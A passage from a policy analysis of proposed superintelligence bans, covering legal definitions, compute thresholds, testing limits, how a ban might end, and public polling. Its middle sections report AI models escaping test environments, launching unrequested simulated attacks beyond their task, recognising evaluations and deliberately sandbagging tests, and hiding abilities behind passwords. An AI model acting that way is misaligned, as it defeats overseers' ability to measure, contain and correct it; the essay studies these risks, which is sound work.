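This is a sensible way to measure progress towards AGI but would make a poor definition of superintelligence. The score stops at 100%, so it cannot separate a system slightly better than people from one vastly better. The total can also mislead. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A later system with the same gap and full marks for everything else would score 90% and fall short of AGI, even if it were far better than any person at several of the other nine abilities.

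A regulator would need harder tests, but even hard tests soon become too easy. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). To test for superintelligence, people would have to set tasks that no person can do and then recognise a good answer. They can do this in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but they could hardly do it in diplomacy or military strategy.

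AI companies have the same problem when they propose their own limits. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has described gradually raising "intelligence limits" as safety techniques improve. Such limits would also require somebody to measure intelligence.

### Power over human authorities

The British bill defines superintelligence without comparing AI with people. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, lists the authorities that a system must be able to defeat or get around: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A model that escaped only its developer, as OpenAI's test models did in July, would not meet the definition on that ground alone.

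The bill's definition is also looser than Sobel's description of the danger. He told MPs that superintelligence could improve itself, replicate itself and resist shutdown, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, but the definition requires none of these abilities. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel also championed, instead uses the wording of ControlAI's German campaign statement, which requires that a superintelligence also be able to upend international stability. A system that could paralyse Britain without much effect on other countries might meet the bill's definition but not the amendment's.

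A definition based on power fits the campaigners' fears more closely than one based on intelligence, since they would worry little about an intelligent system that could not overpower anyone. But whether a system is powerful enough to be banned depends on how well its targets can defend themselves. If the police and the government ran badly protected networks, a moderately good hacking system might be banned, and the same system might become legal once they fixed the faults. A developer could not work out whether its model was lawful without knowing how well the intelligence services defend themselves, and they are unlikely to disclose that. Testers can stage attacks in simulated networks, but a simulation cannot show whether a system could defeat a whole government that was fighting back.

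### Narrower abilities

Precursor capabilities are easier to test because some of them already exist. Besides monitoring computation, ControlAI's draft would require ministers to regulate four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having a skill only if it can use that skill "independently", with people contributing little more than approval or resources, so a hacking tool that a security tester directs step by step would fall outside the rule.

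The American bill bans systems that have a listed trait, whereas the British draft makes it a crime to set out to improve a listed skill materially. An improvement is material if an expert evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase. Evaluators could compare scores before and after training, but the draft does not specify a baseline. After ten successive updates, each making a model 5% better, the final version would be more than 60% better than the original, even though an expert might not consider any single update meaningful. It is also unclear whether a model trained from scratch would be compared with an older model or with nothing.

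The draft's list of skills includes acquiring money. Read literally, this could cover a London firm that improves an automated trading program, and the maximum sentence for the offence is life imprisonment. The draft reduces this risk by covering only skills whose growth reasonably indicates that a system is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers could also exclude trading programs in the detailed description.

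On AI research, the draft comes closer than the American bill to answering the question that Casar could not. It prohibits work on automating AI research when the AI shapes the aims, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. An engineer who asks a model to write a function has specified the design, so this would be legal. But a manager could also satisfy the rule by approving a plan she did not understand. The draft disregards nominal human involvement in its definitions of the four skills, but has no matching rule for research. It also covers AI chip design, which Miotti would have left alone under *A Narrow Path*.

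A regulator might at least be able to put a number on the American bill's phrase "greatly accelerate". In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. A regulator could decide that doubling the pace counts as "greatly". But METR could make this estimate only after the acceleration had happened, so a similar study could show that a company had crossed the line but would come too late to prevent it.

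### The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the definitions because people disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI's president thought it could qualify, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of such claims, disputed this, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

Astra's results are very uneven. It scored nearly perfectly on research mathematics, and *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it is the first model OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for hacking ability. It did worse on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation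 did not claim that Astra is AGI.

| Line | Does it cover Astra? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence: outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No | People still do better on the puzzles under standard conditions |
| American summary of 3 September: matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | Almost certainly | Mathematics, programming and hacking already make a fairly broad range |
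| American bill as introduced: exceeds humans in most domains | No clear answer | It depends on which humans, and on how a court counts domains |
| American bill's precursor traits | Yes, on a plain reading | Hacking ability is enough |
| British definition: power to defeat the authorities | Probably not | Nobody has shown such power, but nobody can safely test for it |
| British draft's precursor skills | Its training, but not its use | The offence is improving a skill, and OpenAI's own rating suggests an improvement |
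| Aguirre's rules for systems strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Probably | It works with little supervision and matches experts in several fields |
| Draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP | New training, but not use | The treaty would let people keep existing models |
| American pause at 10²⁵ operations | Almost certainly | OpenAI had probably passed this scale with GPT-4 |
| Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | No answer from outside | Only a record of the computation could settle it |

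The definitions of superintelligence itself either allow Astra or give no usable answer, except for the September summary, which the sponsors replaced. The rules that clearly cover Astra are aimed at earlier stages. Someone who thinks Astra is safe enough will conclude that those rules are too broad. The American sponsors would probably disagree. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists hacking, automated research and the creation of "never-before-seen viruses" among the things that AI models can already do.

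Anyone applying these definitions also has to decide which version of a system they cover. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. The British government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with those protections switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A ban on capabilities should probably apply to the unprotected model, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the protections. The September summary did this by including any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, but the later press release leaves that phrase out of its definition.

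### Why testing comes too late

Most of these definitions require testing a system that already exists. Aguirre warns of the pressure to use such a system and the risk of theft. It might also escape during the test, as happened at OpenAI. The draft treaty allows for testing partly trained versions, which would give earlier warning. This would not help much if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly between two checks, or only after the developer connected the finished model to better tools.

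The two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the same model, which gained 37 percentage points when testers changed the software around it. A test can prove that a system has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right method. This also makes it hard for a regulator enforcing a ban to establish that a system cannot do the forbidden thing.

The system may also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the testing company Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with documents warning that a high score would lead to the removal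 of their arithmetic skills. Several models deliberately gave wrong answers. The situation was artificial, and the documents made the reason to do badly almost explicit. But a ban would create a real reason to do badly, since a system that scored too well would have to be destroyed or weakened.

Companies now want high test scores because these attract customers, but under a ban on capabilities a company would want its model to score just below the limit. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that a developer could train a model to hide a chosen ability unless the user entered a password, so an inspector without the password would see a weaker model.

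Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), found that training a model on a few good demonstrations of a task was often enough to recover an ability that earlier training had hidden. Inspectors could use this method, but they would need access to the model's training process and examples of skilled performance. Human experts can provide examples of hacking, but nobody could provide examples of superhuman strategy, so the method works worst for the abilities that a ban on superintelligence would target.

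ControlAI's draft tries to intervene before testing. Developers would have to filter out training data that could improve the four skills and avoid rewarding behaviour that develops them. They would also have to manage other abilities that could carry over to those skills, which is harder. Even if a company removes hacking manuals from the data, a model can become good at hacking by learning to find bugs in software, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

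### How a limit on computation ages

Limits on training computation avoid the problem of testing a model too late, because the developer knows the total before training begins. But the total does not reliably indicate how capable the model will be.

The American pause would stop a company from repeating GPT-4's training run but would let it repeat those of two newer models, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and they describe models at this scale as near the frontier. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, which better models had long since replaced by 2025, took four or five times as much. Epoch AI's database lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

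| Limit on training | Where it appears | Which of these four models exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Miotti's 2023 cap and the draft treaty | All four |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | PauseAI's proposal and the American pause | GPT-4 and Grok 4 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | A transparency bill in Illinois, which is not a ban | Grok 4 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's cap | None |

Each of these limits becomes looser as methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today after about 2.1 years. If they become six times as efficient each year, which may happen if AI takes over more of the research, this would take about 1.3 years. A run at the threshold of the American pause could match a run at Aguirre's cap today after 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one.

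The slower rate fits GPT-4 reasonably well. A model trained at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP needs a twentyfold improvement in methods to match one trained on 2 × 10²⁵, which takes about 2.7 years at threefold a year. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so a model trained at the ceiling could have matched it by the end of 2025, about when the treaty appeared. The ceiling would therefore be much less strict in practice than it looks. Methods would probably improve more slowly under a ban, however, because researchers discover many of them by running large experiments and train some smaller models on the answers of larger ones.

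The head of the proposed American department could lower the limit every year, but at sixfold a year, a threshold that was right in January would be six times too high by December. To keep the American threshold at the same level of capability for five years, the department would have to reduce it from 10²⁵ operations to about 4 × 10²² at the slower rate, or about 1.3 × 10²¹ at the faster one. Sixteen H100 chips running at half speed would need a month to reach the first figure and less than a day to reach the second. By then the rule would cover ordinary university laboratories and small firms, and a computation threshold would have lost its main advantage of affecting almost no one.

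A cost threshold goes out of date even faster than a computation threshold. The bill before the Illinois General Assembly covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or whose computation cost more than $100 million. If chips double in performance per dollar every two and a half years, the same money buys four times as much computation after five years. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, $100 million would by then pay for a model that would have cost about $97 billion at the start.

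Aguirre and the American sponsors combine a limit on computation with tests of ability, which makes sense because the two fail in different circumstances. The limit can stop a huge training run before anyone knows what it will produce, and the tests can catch a small model that is unexpectedly strong. Neither would catch a small model that its developer kept secret.

### Whether a vague law is good enough

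Supporters of a ban can reply, as Tegmark did with his example of child labour, that laws rarely define their terms exactly. American antitrust law forbids contracts "in restraint of trade" without listing them. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that this was too vague for a criminal law, reasoning that people often have to judge matters of degree and risk punishment if a jury disagrees. Officials can also look for something they cannot define. According to Westminster Brief, the British government told the House of Lords in January 2026 that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. In the same answer, it said the AI Security Institute's work on emerging risks covers "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence".

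Britain has banned substances by their effects, including substances nobody had yet invented. Chemists used to stay ahead of the drug laws by slightly altering banned molecules, so the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 covers the production and supply of any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol and caffeine. The comparison supports a broad definition, but a ban on new drugs is easier to enforce. Police can wait until somebody sells a drug, and a mistake does limited damage. A laboratory can also safely test a small sample of a new drug, which is not possible with a superintelligence.

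Courts clarify vague terms by deciding cases, as they have done in antitrust law for more than a century. With superintelligence, judges would have to start with borderline systems like Astra and expert witnesses who disagree, because the first clear case would be the disaster the law exists to prevent.

Severe punishments make an enforceable definition harder to write. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The American bill defines a precursor as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and judges would have even less experience to draw on in estimating that. The bill also lists specific traits, which would help it survive a challenge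 because prosecutors could rely on one of them instead of the general phrase.

A vague definition does less harm when nobody can be punished for building a system that meets it. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley defines superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed humans across most domains and potentially modify itself to avoid control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The government would test systems for signs of superintelligence, and developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill does not forbid superintelligence, so a developer whose system was wrongly judged superintelligent would not have broken the law by building it. The same mistake under the Sanders bill could send someone to prison.

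Leaving the details to a regulator solves part of the problem. Under ControlAI's draft, ministers would set precautions for developers, publish the evidence for them and review that assessment at least every six months. Companies would have detailed rules to follow each day, and ministers could change those rules without a new Act. Ministers could also set test thresholds, but a result on either side of a threshold would not be conclusive. This would discourage companies from training a model to score just below the limit, but a company could pass every official test and still face prosecution.

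Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would have to state clearly that the new department may decide what counts as a domain or which humans a system must beat. Those decisions are partly political. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across a range of abilities becomes unacceptable, and no test can determine that.

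A regulator can enforce a vague standard more easily if companies need its approval before they train a system, because doubt then leads to a delay instead of a court case. Aguirre's rules for the strongest systems work this way, though requiring approval brings a ban closer to the licensing that Tegmark defended. The British draft relies more on criminal law and on ministers, who must specify the four skills. A government that disliked the ban could describe those skills so narrowly that they covered almost nothing, and prosecutors would then have to rely on the definition of superintelligence itself.

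## What would have to happen for a ban to end

Most of the proposals only partly settle how a ban would end. Some set a condition for lifting it but don't say who would decide whether that condition had been met. The draft treaty says who would decide but doesn't bind them to any condition.

| What would end the ban | Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Could a minority block the end, or force it? |
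|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period | The 2023 letter (six months) and *A Narrow Path* (20 years), both as minimums | Nobody, if the period alone counted | The date | Neither |
| Scientific consensus and public consent | The Future of Life Institute's Statement | Not specified | Agreement among scientists and support from the public | Depends on the shares required |
| A mature science of AI safety | *A Narrow Path* after its 20 years, and Aguirre | Governments, or an international agency | Reliable measurements and guarantees | Depends on voting rules that nobody has written |
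| A decision by treaty members | Scher and colleagues | The Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Whatever the council accepts | Either country could block it, and the two together could force it |
| Never | The British and American bills | A later Parliament or Congress | None required | In Britain, hardly. In the United States, 41 senators could usually block repeal |

No proposal would end a ban just because a set time had passed. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A fixed-term ban can also outlast the evidence for it. Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops in 2005. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment, but parliament has kept extending the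 ban.

A "permanent" ban can be the easiest kind to end. One British Parliament cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal Sobel's bill without needing any evidence about safety. ControlAI's draft has no expiry clause for the ban, but ministers' emergency orders to a company would expire after six months unless ministers reviewed them and gave Parliament their reasons for renewal.

American law is harder to undo, since a repeal would face the same filibuster and veto as the ban itself. Sanders's separate bill to halt data-centre construction adds another obstacle. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its text, which keeps the halt in place until a new law "expressly terminates the moratorium". A company could not persuade a judge that another AI law had ended the halt by implication.

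A ban could also end without anyone concluding that superintelligence was safe. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They would be acting on intelligence reports about a rival, and might give little weight to their scientists' doubts.

### What counts as broad scientific consensus

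Researchers have measured scientific consensus most often in climate science, and their results depend on whom they count. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) rated the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers. About two-thirds took no position on whether people were causing global warming, and 97% of the rest agreed that they were. *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Doran and Zimmerman, 2009) surveyed more than 3,000 earth scientists. Of these, 82% considered human activity a significant cause of warming, compared with 97% of the 77 active climate specialists who answered.

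Medical researchers often use the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again. *Defining consensus* (Diamond et al., 2014) reviewed 100 such studies and found that the typical threshold for consensus was 75% agreement.

AI researchers are well short of that on safety. The 38% figure that Scher and colleagues cite comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. So at most 62% put the risk below 10%, and no nuclear regulator would accept a 10% risk.

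The question scientists are asked matters at least as much as the share who must agree. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, seven points short of the Delphi threshold for consensus. But almost half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A government that asked whether superintelligence would probably go well could therefore declare a consensus while many of the scientists in it feared a catastrophe.

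Choosing the scientists is harder than in climate research. People who work on AI safety often chose the field because they were worried about AI, while people who build the largest models often chose that work because they were not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them.

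More discussion may not do much to produce a consensus. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. At the end, the typical concerned participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither figure had moved far. A consensus would probably need a new kind of evidence, such as a method of control that kept working as models improved.

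Opponents of a ban can fairly object that its supporters require consensus to lift it but not to impose it. In a 2025 survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, about 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. Supporters can reply that wrongly imposing a ban is a less serious mistake than wrongly allowing development, since a legislature can later repeal an unnecessary ban but may be unable to undo a disaster. That reply justifies requiring stronger evidence to lift a ban than to impose one, but it does not establish how much stronger.

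A law could make the condition for ending a ban usable by appointing a panel to judge a single project. Each member might estimate the chance that the project would lead to a permanent loss of human control, and the ban would end for that project if enough members put the chance below a stated level. On a panel of 100, 26 members could block the project if 75% had to agree, and six could block it if 95% had to agree. Whoever appointed the panel would have most of the power, so the appointments would need as much protection from companies and ministers as the vote.

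### What counts as strong public buy-in

Governments have several ways to find out whether the public consents to a technology, and the results can conflict. Britain used three of them when it legalised mitochondrial donation, a treatment that replaces faulty genetic material in an egg or embryo with a donor's. British law had forbidden the treatment but let Parliament permit it by regulation. An expert panel reviewed the science several times and found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, and the fertility regulator ran surveys and public meetings. The government then held an open consultation, which drew more replies from opponents than from supporters. The Commons still approved the treatment in 2015, by 382 votes to 128.

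A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology had ever met the Statement's conditions. The closest example is mitochondrial donation, where scientific review and a public process led to the end of a legal ban. However, mitochondrial donation mainly affects the families who choose it, whereas a superintelligence could affect everyone, including people in countries that never voted on it.

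Aguirre wants such a decision to be made "deliberately by humanity as a whole", but no existing institution can do that. A two-thirds majority in the United Nations General Assembly could represent only about 8% of the world's people. A worldwide referendum would give India and China more than a third of the votes. If every country had to agree, any one of them could keep the ban in place forever. A simple global majority could impose the risk on countries that had voted against ending the ban. The Statement's wording allows any of these procedures.

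In 1976, after residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA, the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed eight residents to study them, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil firm. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Ordinary people can evidently judge a technical question if they have time and access to experts who disagree. A panel on superintelligence would need both, and it would also have to decide what to do if the experts never agreed.

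### Whether a ban prevents the research that could end it

Dean Ball objects to the Statement on the grounds that a ban would stop scientists from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. The same objection applies to every conditional ban, so if he is right, all of them would in effect be permanent.

The main question is whether evidence from weaker systems would apply to superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in an interview that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, a control method that works on every model below that point could fail just above it.

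Stopping early makes this problem worse. In his talk on the treaty, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where it is sensible to brake well before the edge. But the earlier development stops, the less the remaining systems resemble the one scientists want to understand.

#### Proof

Aguirre proposes using mathematical proof so that nobody has to test a finished superintelligence. In its chapter on Tool AI, Keep the Future Human suggests that proof-writing AI could extend the method from short programs to "wrappers", the programs that surround a model and control what it can do. Engineers might prove, for example, that a wrapper never sends a command to the outside world without a person's signed approval, and they would not have to understand the model to do so.

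The proof would not show that the supervisor had good reason to approve. If a superintelligence talked its supervisor into signing, the wrapper would still work as proved. Proofs could therefore rule out some ways of escaping, most plausibly those through software, but not persuasion.

#### Weaker systems

Researchers can also study the control problem on a small scale. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label answers to a set of questions, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, which contained many mistakes. This imitates people supervising something smarter than themselves. With the best method on language tasks, GPT-4 performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its teacher but below its own ability. They concede that the imitation is imperfect, because human errors might be easier for a superhuman model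 to copy than the weaker model's errors were for GPT-4.

Experiments like this can show more reliably that people are not ready than that they are. Scher and colleagues note that users can still talk current models into breaking their developers' rules, and that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. If nobody can fix these faults in weak systems, the ban should stay. Fixing them would not be enough to lift it, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues ask for both years of success and agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence.

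#### Limited exceptions

A ban could let a few supervised researchers work closer to the limit it sets. Scher and colleagues include a single, globally monitored project among their possible conditions for lifting the treaty's restrictions, so the end of the ban might look more like one controlled exception than general permission. Ball would object that whoever ran the project would have a monopoly.

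Under ControlAI's draft of the British bill, a developer charged with intentionally working towards superintelligence could not plead that the work was meant to be beneficial, or that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The law would also bind the government, so the AI Security Institute could not build a superintelligence to study it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the Statement, has since described a slower route with his co-authors in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. One co-author told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development might take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Because systems would keep improving, researchers could check at each step whether their methods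 still worked. This avoids most of the circularity, but it is a slowdown rather than a ban, and it depends on people recognising the dangerous step before they take it.

None of these methods would produce near-certainty, so Ball's objection succeeds if ending the ban requires it. The objection is weaker if the ban could end at a stated level of risk, as regulators accept for reactors. Scientists could make progress towards showing that level had been met while the ban was in place, but if Irving's phase shift is real, the last part of the evidence would have to come from theory or from a supervised exception to the ban.

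### Two research pauses that ended

The recombinant DNA pause is the precedent that supporters of a halt like best. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and those that inserted DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules that matched containment to estimated risk. Some prominent biologists, including James Watson, thought the rules unnecessary but could not block them. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of American medical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

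The scientists at Asilomar had a plan for containing the experiments before they knew the experiments were safe. The plan included using bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside a laboratory. Evidence of safety came later, partly from an experiment that critics had feared. Under maximum containment, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was much less infectious than the virus itself. Officials then relaxed the rules.

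A supervised exception solved the circularity problem for recombinant DNA. It worked because a sealed laboratory can hold a bacterium whatever its genes do, and because one mistake would probably have affected a limited number of people. Whether any containment would hold a superintelligence is disputed. In 2026, OpenAI models that were far from superintelligent escaped a test environment.

The American pause on gain-of-function research is a closer political parallel. These experiments make a virus more dangerous or contagious in order to study it. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for such experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. Officials commissioned a study of the risks and benefits that ran to more than 1,000 pages, and an advisory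 board spent over a year on recommendations.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing each project. The government did not wait for scientists to agree on whether the work was worth the danger, or seek public consent for particular projects. In 2019, *Science* revealed that the department had privately approved two of the disputed bird-flu studies. President Trump halted funding for dangerous experiments again in 2025, pending a new policy.

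Both pauses ended because officials or scientists had agreed on how to do the work. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end the same way, once a regulator had rules and a review process. That precedent is a reason to doubt that the Statement's much harder conditions would survive pressure from industry. A government that wanted superintelligence could set up a review board, call its approval a consensus and lift the ban.

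### Whether the ban should be permanent

The possibility of such a shortcut is one reason to make a ban permanent rather than set conditions for ending it. A company that expects the ban to end has reason to keep its chips and researchers ready and to lobby for an easy test. A permanent ban would give investors less reason to fund this. It would also suit people whose objections have nothing to do with control. A proof of safety would not reassure Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who called superintelligence immoral, or a worker who expected superintelligence to take her job.

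A permanent ban would also sacrifice less than it seems to if it could still be repealed. Keep the Future Human argues that people can wait until they can build such a system safely and "almost everyone" will still get the benefits, whereas a rushed attempt could kill everyone. The exceptions are people who die during the wait, and the argument leaves open how many lives might be lost to the delay. But it applies equally to a conditional ban, so it supports waiting but not making the ban permanent.

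One argument against a permanent ban is that governments and companies would have less reason to fund work on controlling superintelligence if nobody could ever use the results, although the same work would also make weaker systems safer. A permanent ban would also lose supporters such as Bengio, who wants a safe way forward, and would require governments to keep policing chips and research long after better methods had made superintelligence cheap to build. If the ban eventually failed, people would face superintelligence with less safety research than a conditional ban might have produced.

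A permanent ban binds people who may know much more than today's legislators. Those people could repeal it, but without conditions agreed in advance, they would have to invent a safety test during the political fight over repeal. Legislators could give each side most of what it wants by setting no end date, letting no condition lift the ban automatically, and requiring both a published scientific assessment and a new vote before anyone built a superintelligence. Companies could then pass the scientific assessment and still lose the vote, but this would satisfy people who object to superintelligence on moral grounds only as long as they had the votes to keep the ban.

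## What polls say about a ban and how the wording changes the answer

Supporters of a ban most often cite a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned for the launch of its Statement in October 2025. The institute reports that 64% of Americans think nobody should build superhuman AI until it is safe and controllable, and only 5% support fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe and controllable. In other polls, support for some kind of halt or ban has ranged from under a fifth to three-quarters of people, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions.

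### The poll behind the Statement

Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI would act on its own and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, much like Aguirre's full AGI. "Superhuman" AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the definition in the Statement's preamble. Respondents also chose between ways of developing each kind:

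| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| The pollster's "ambiguous" group | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 12% | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |

The figures for normal business processes come from subtracting the 5% from the pollster's "bought in" group. They are rough because Bryson Gillette's breakdown puts 17% of adults in that group for expert-level AI, while its summary puts the share at just under 10%. The split between 30% and 34% appears in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

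Adding the top two answers is a fair way to count people who oppose building superhuman AI now, but the total is misleading as evidence of support for one particular policy. The launch press release by Hardin describes the 64% as people who think superintelligence should wait for "scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable", though nearly half of them had chosen "never". The conditional answer, as Bryson Gillette describes it, also omits the Statement's second condition, public support.

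In the same press release, Tegmark claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently got this figure by subtracting the 5% who wanted the fastest development from 100%. That counts the ambiguous group as opponents of a race, along with the roughly 11% who would let companies proceed in the normal way.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a second 64% figure that is easy to confuse with the well-known one. It is the share who supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The pause would go further in one respect, because it would stop work on systems well short of superintelligence.

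### Other polls since 2023

Campaign groups had asked about superintelligence earlier. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that wants tighter regulation, began in August 2023 with a YouGov poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down, according to Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). YouGov also asked on behalf of the AI Policy Institute whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, and 63% said yes, according to *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI*. That October, 60% agreed in response to a similar question in Britain, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). A second British survey, reported in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), asked about several prohibitions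 separately.

News organisations took up the subject in September 2026, after the summer's escapes and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said many of his colleagues feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Politico hired the research firm Public First to poll six countries. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results, and the Ukrainian-language Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the ranges across all six. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers the broadcaster's survey with YouGov, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports Opinium's survey for the British radio station.

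Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a poll on the Sanders and Casar proposal by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Bryson Gillette returned to the subject just before the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on the pace of AI and what the government's priorities for it should be.

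| Date | Sample | Sponsor and pollster | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
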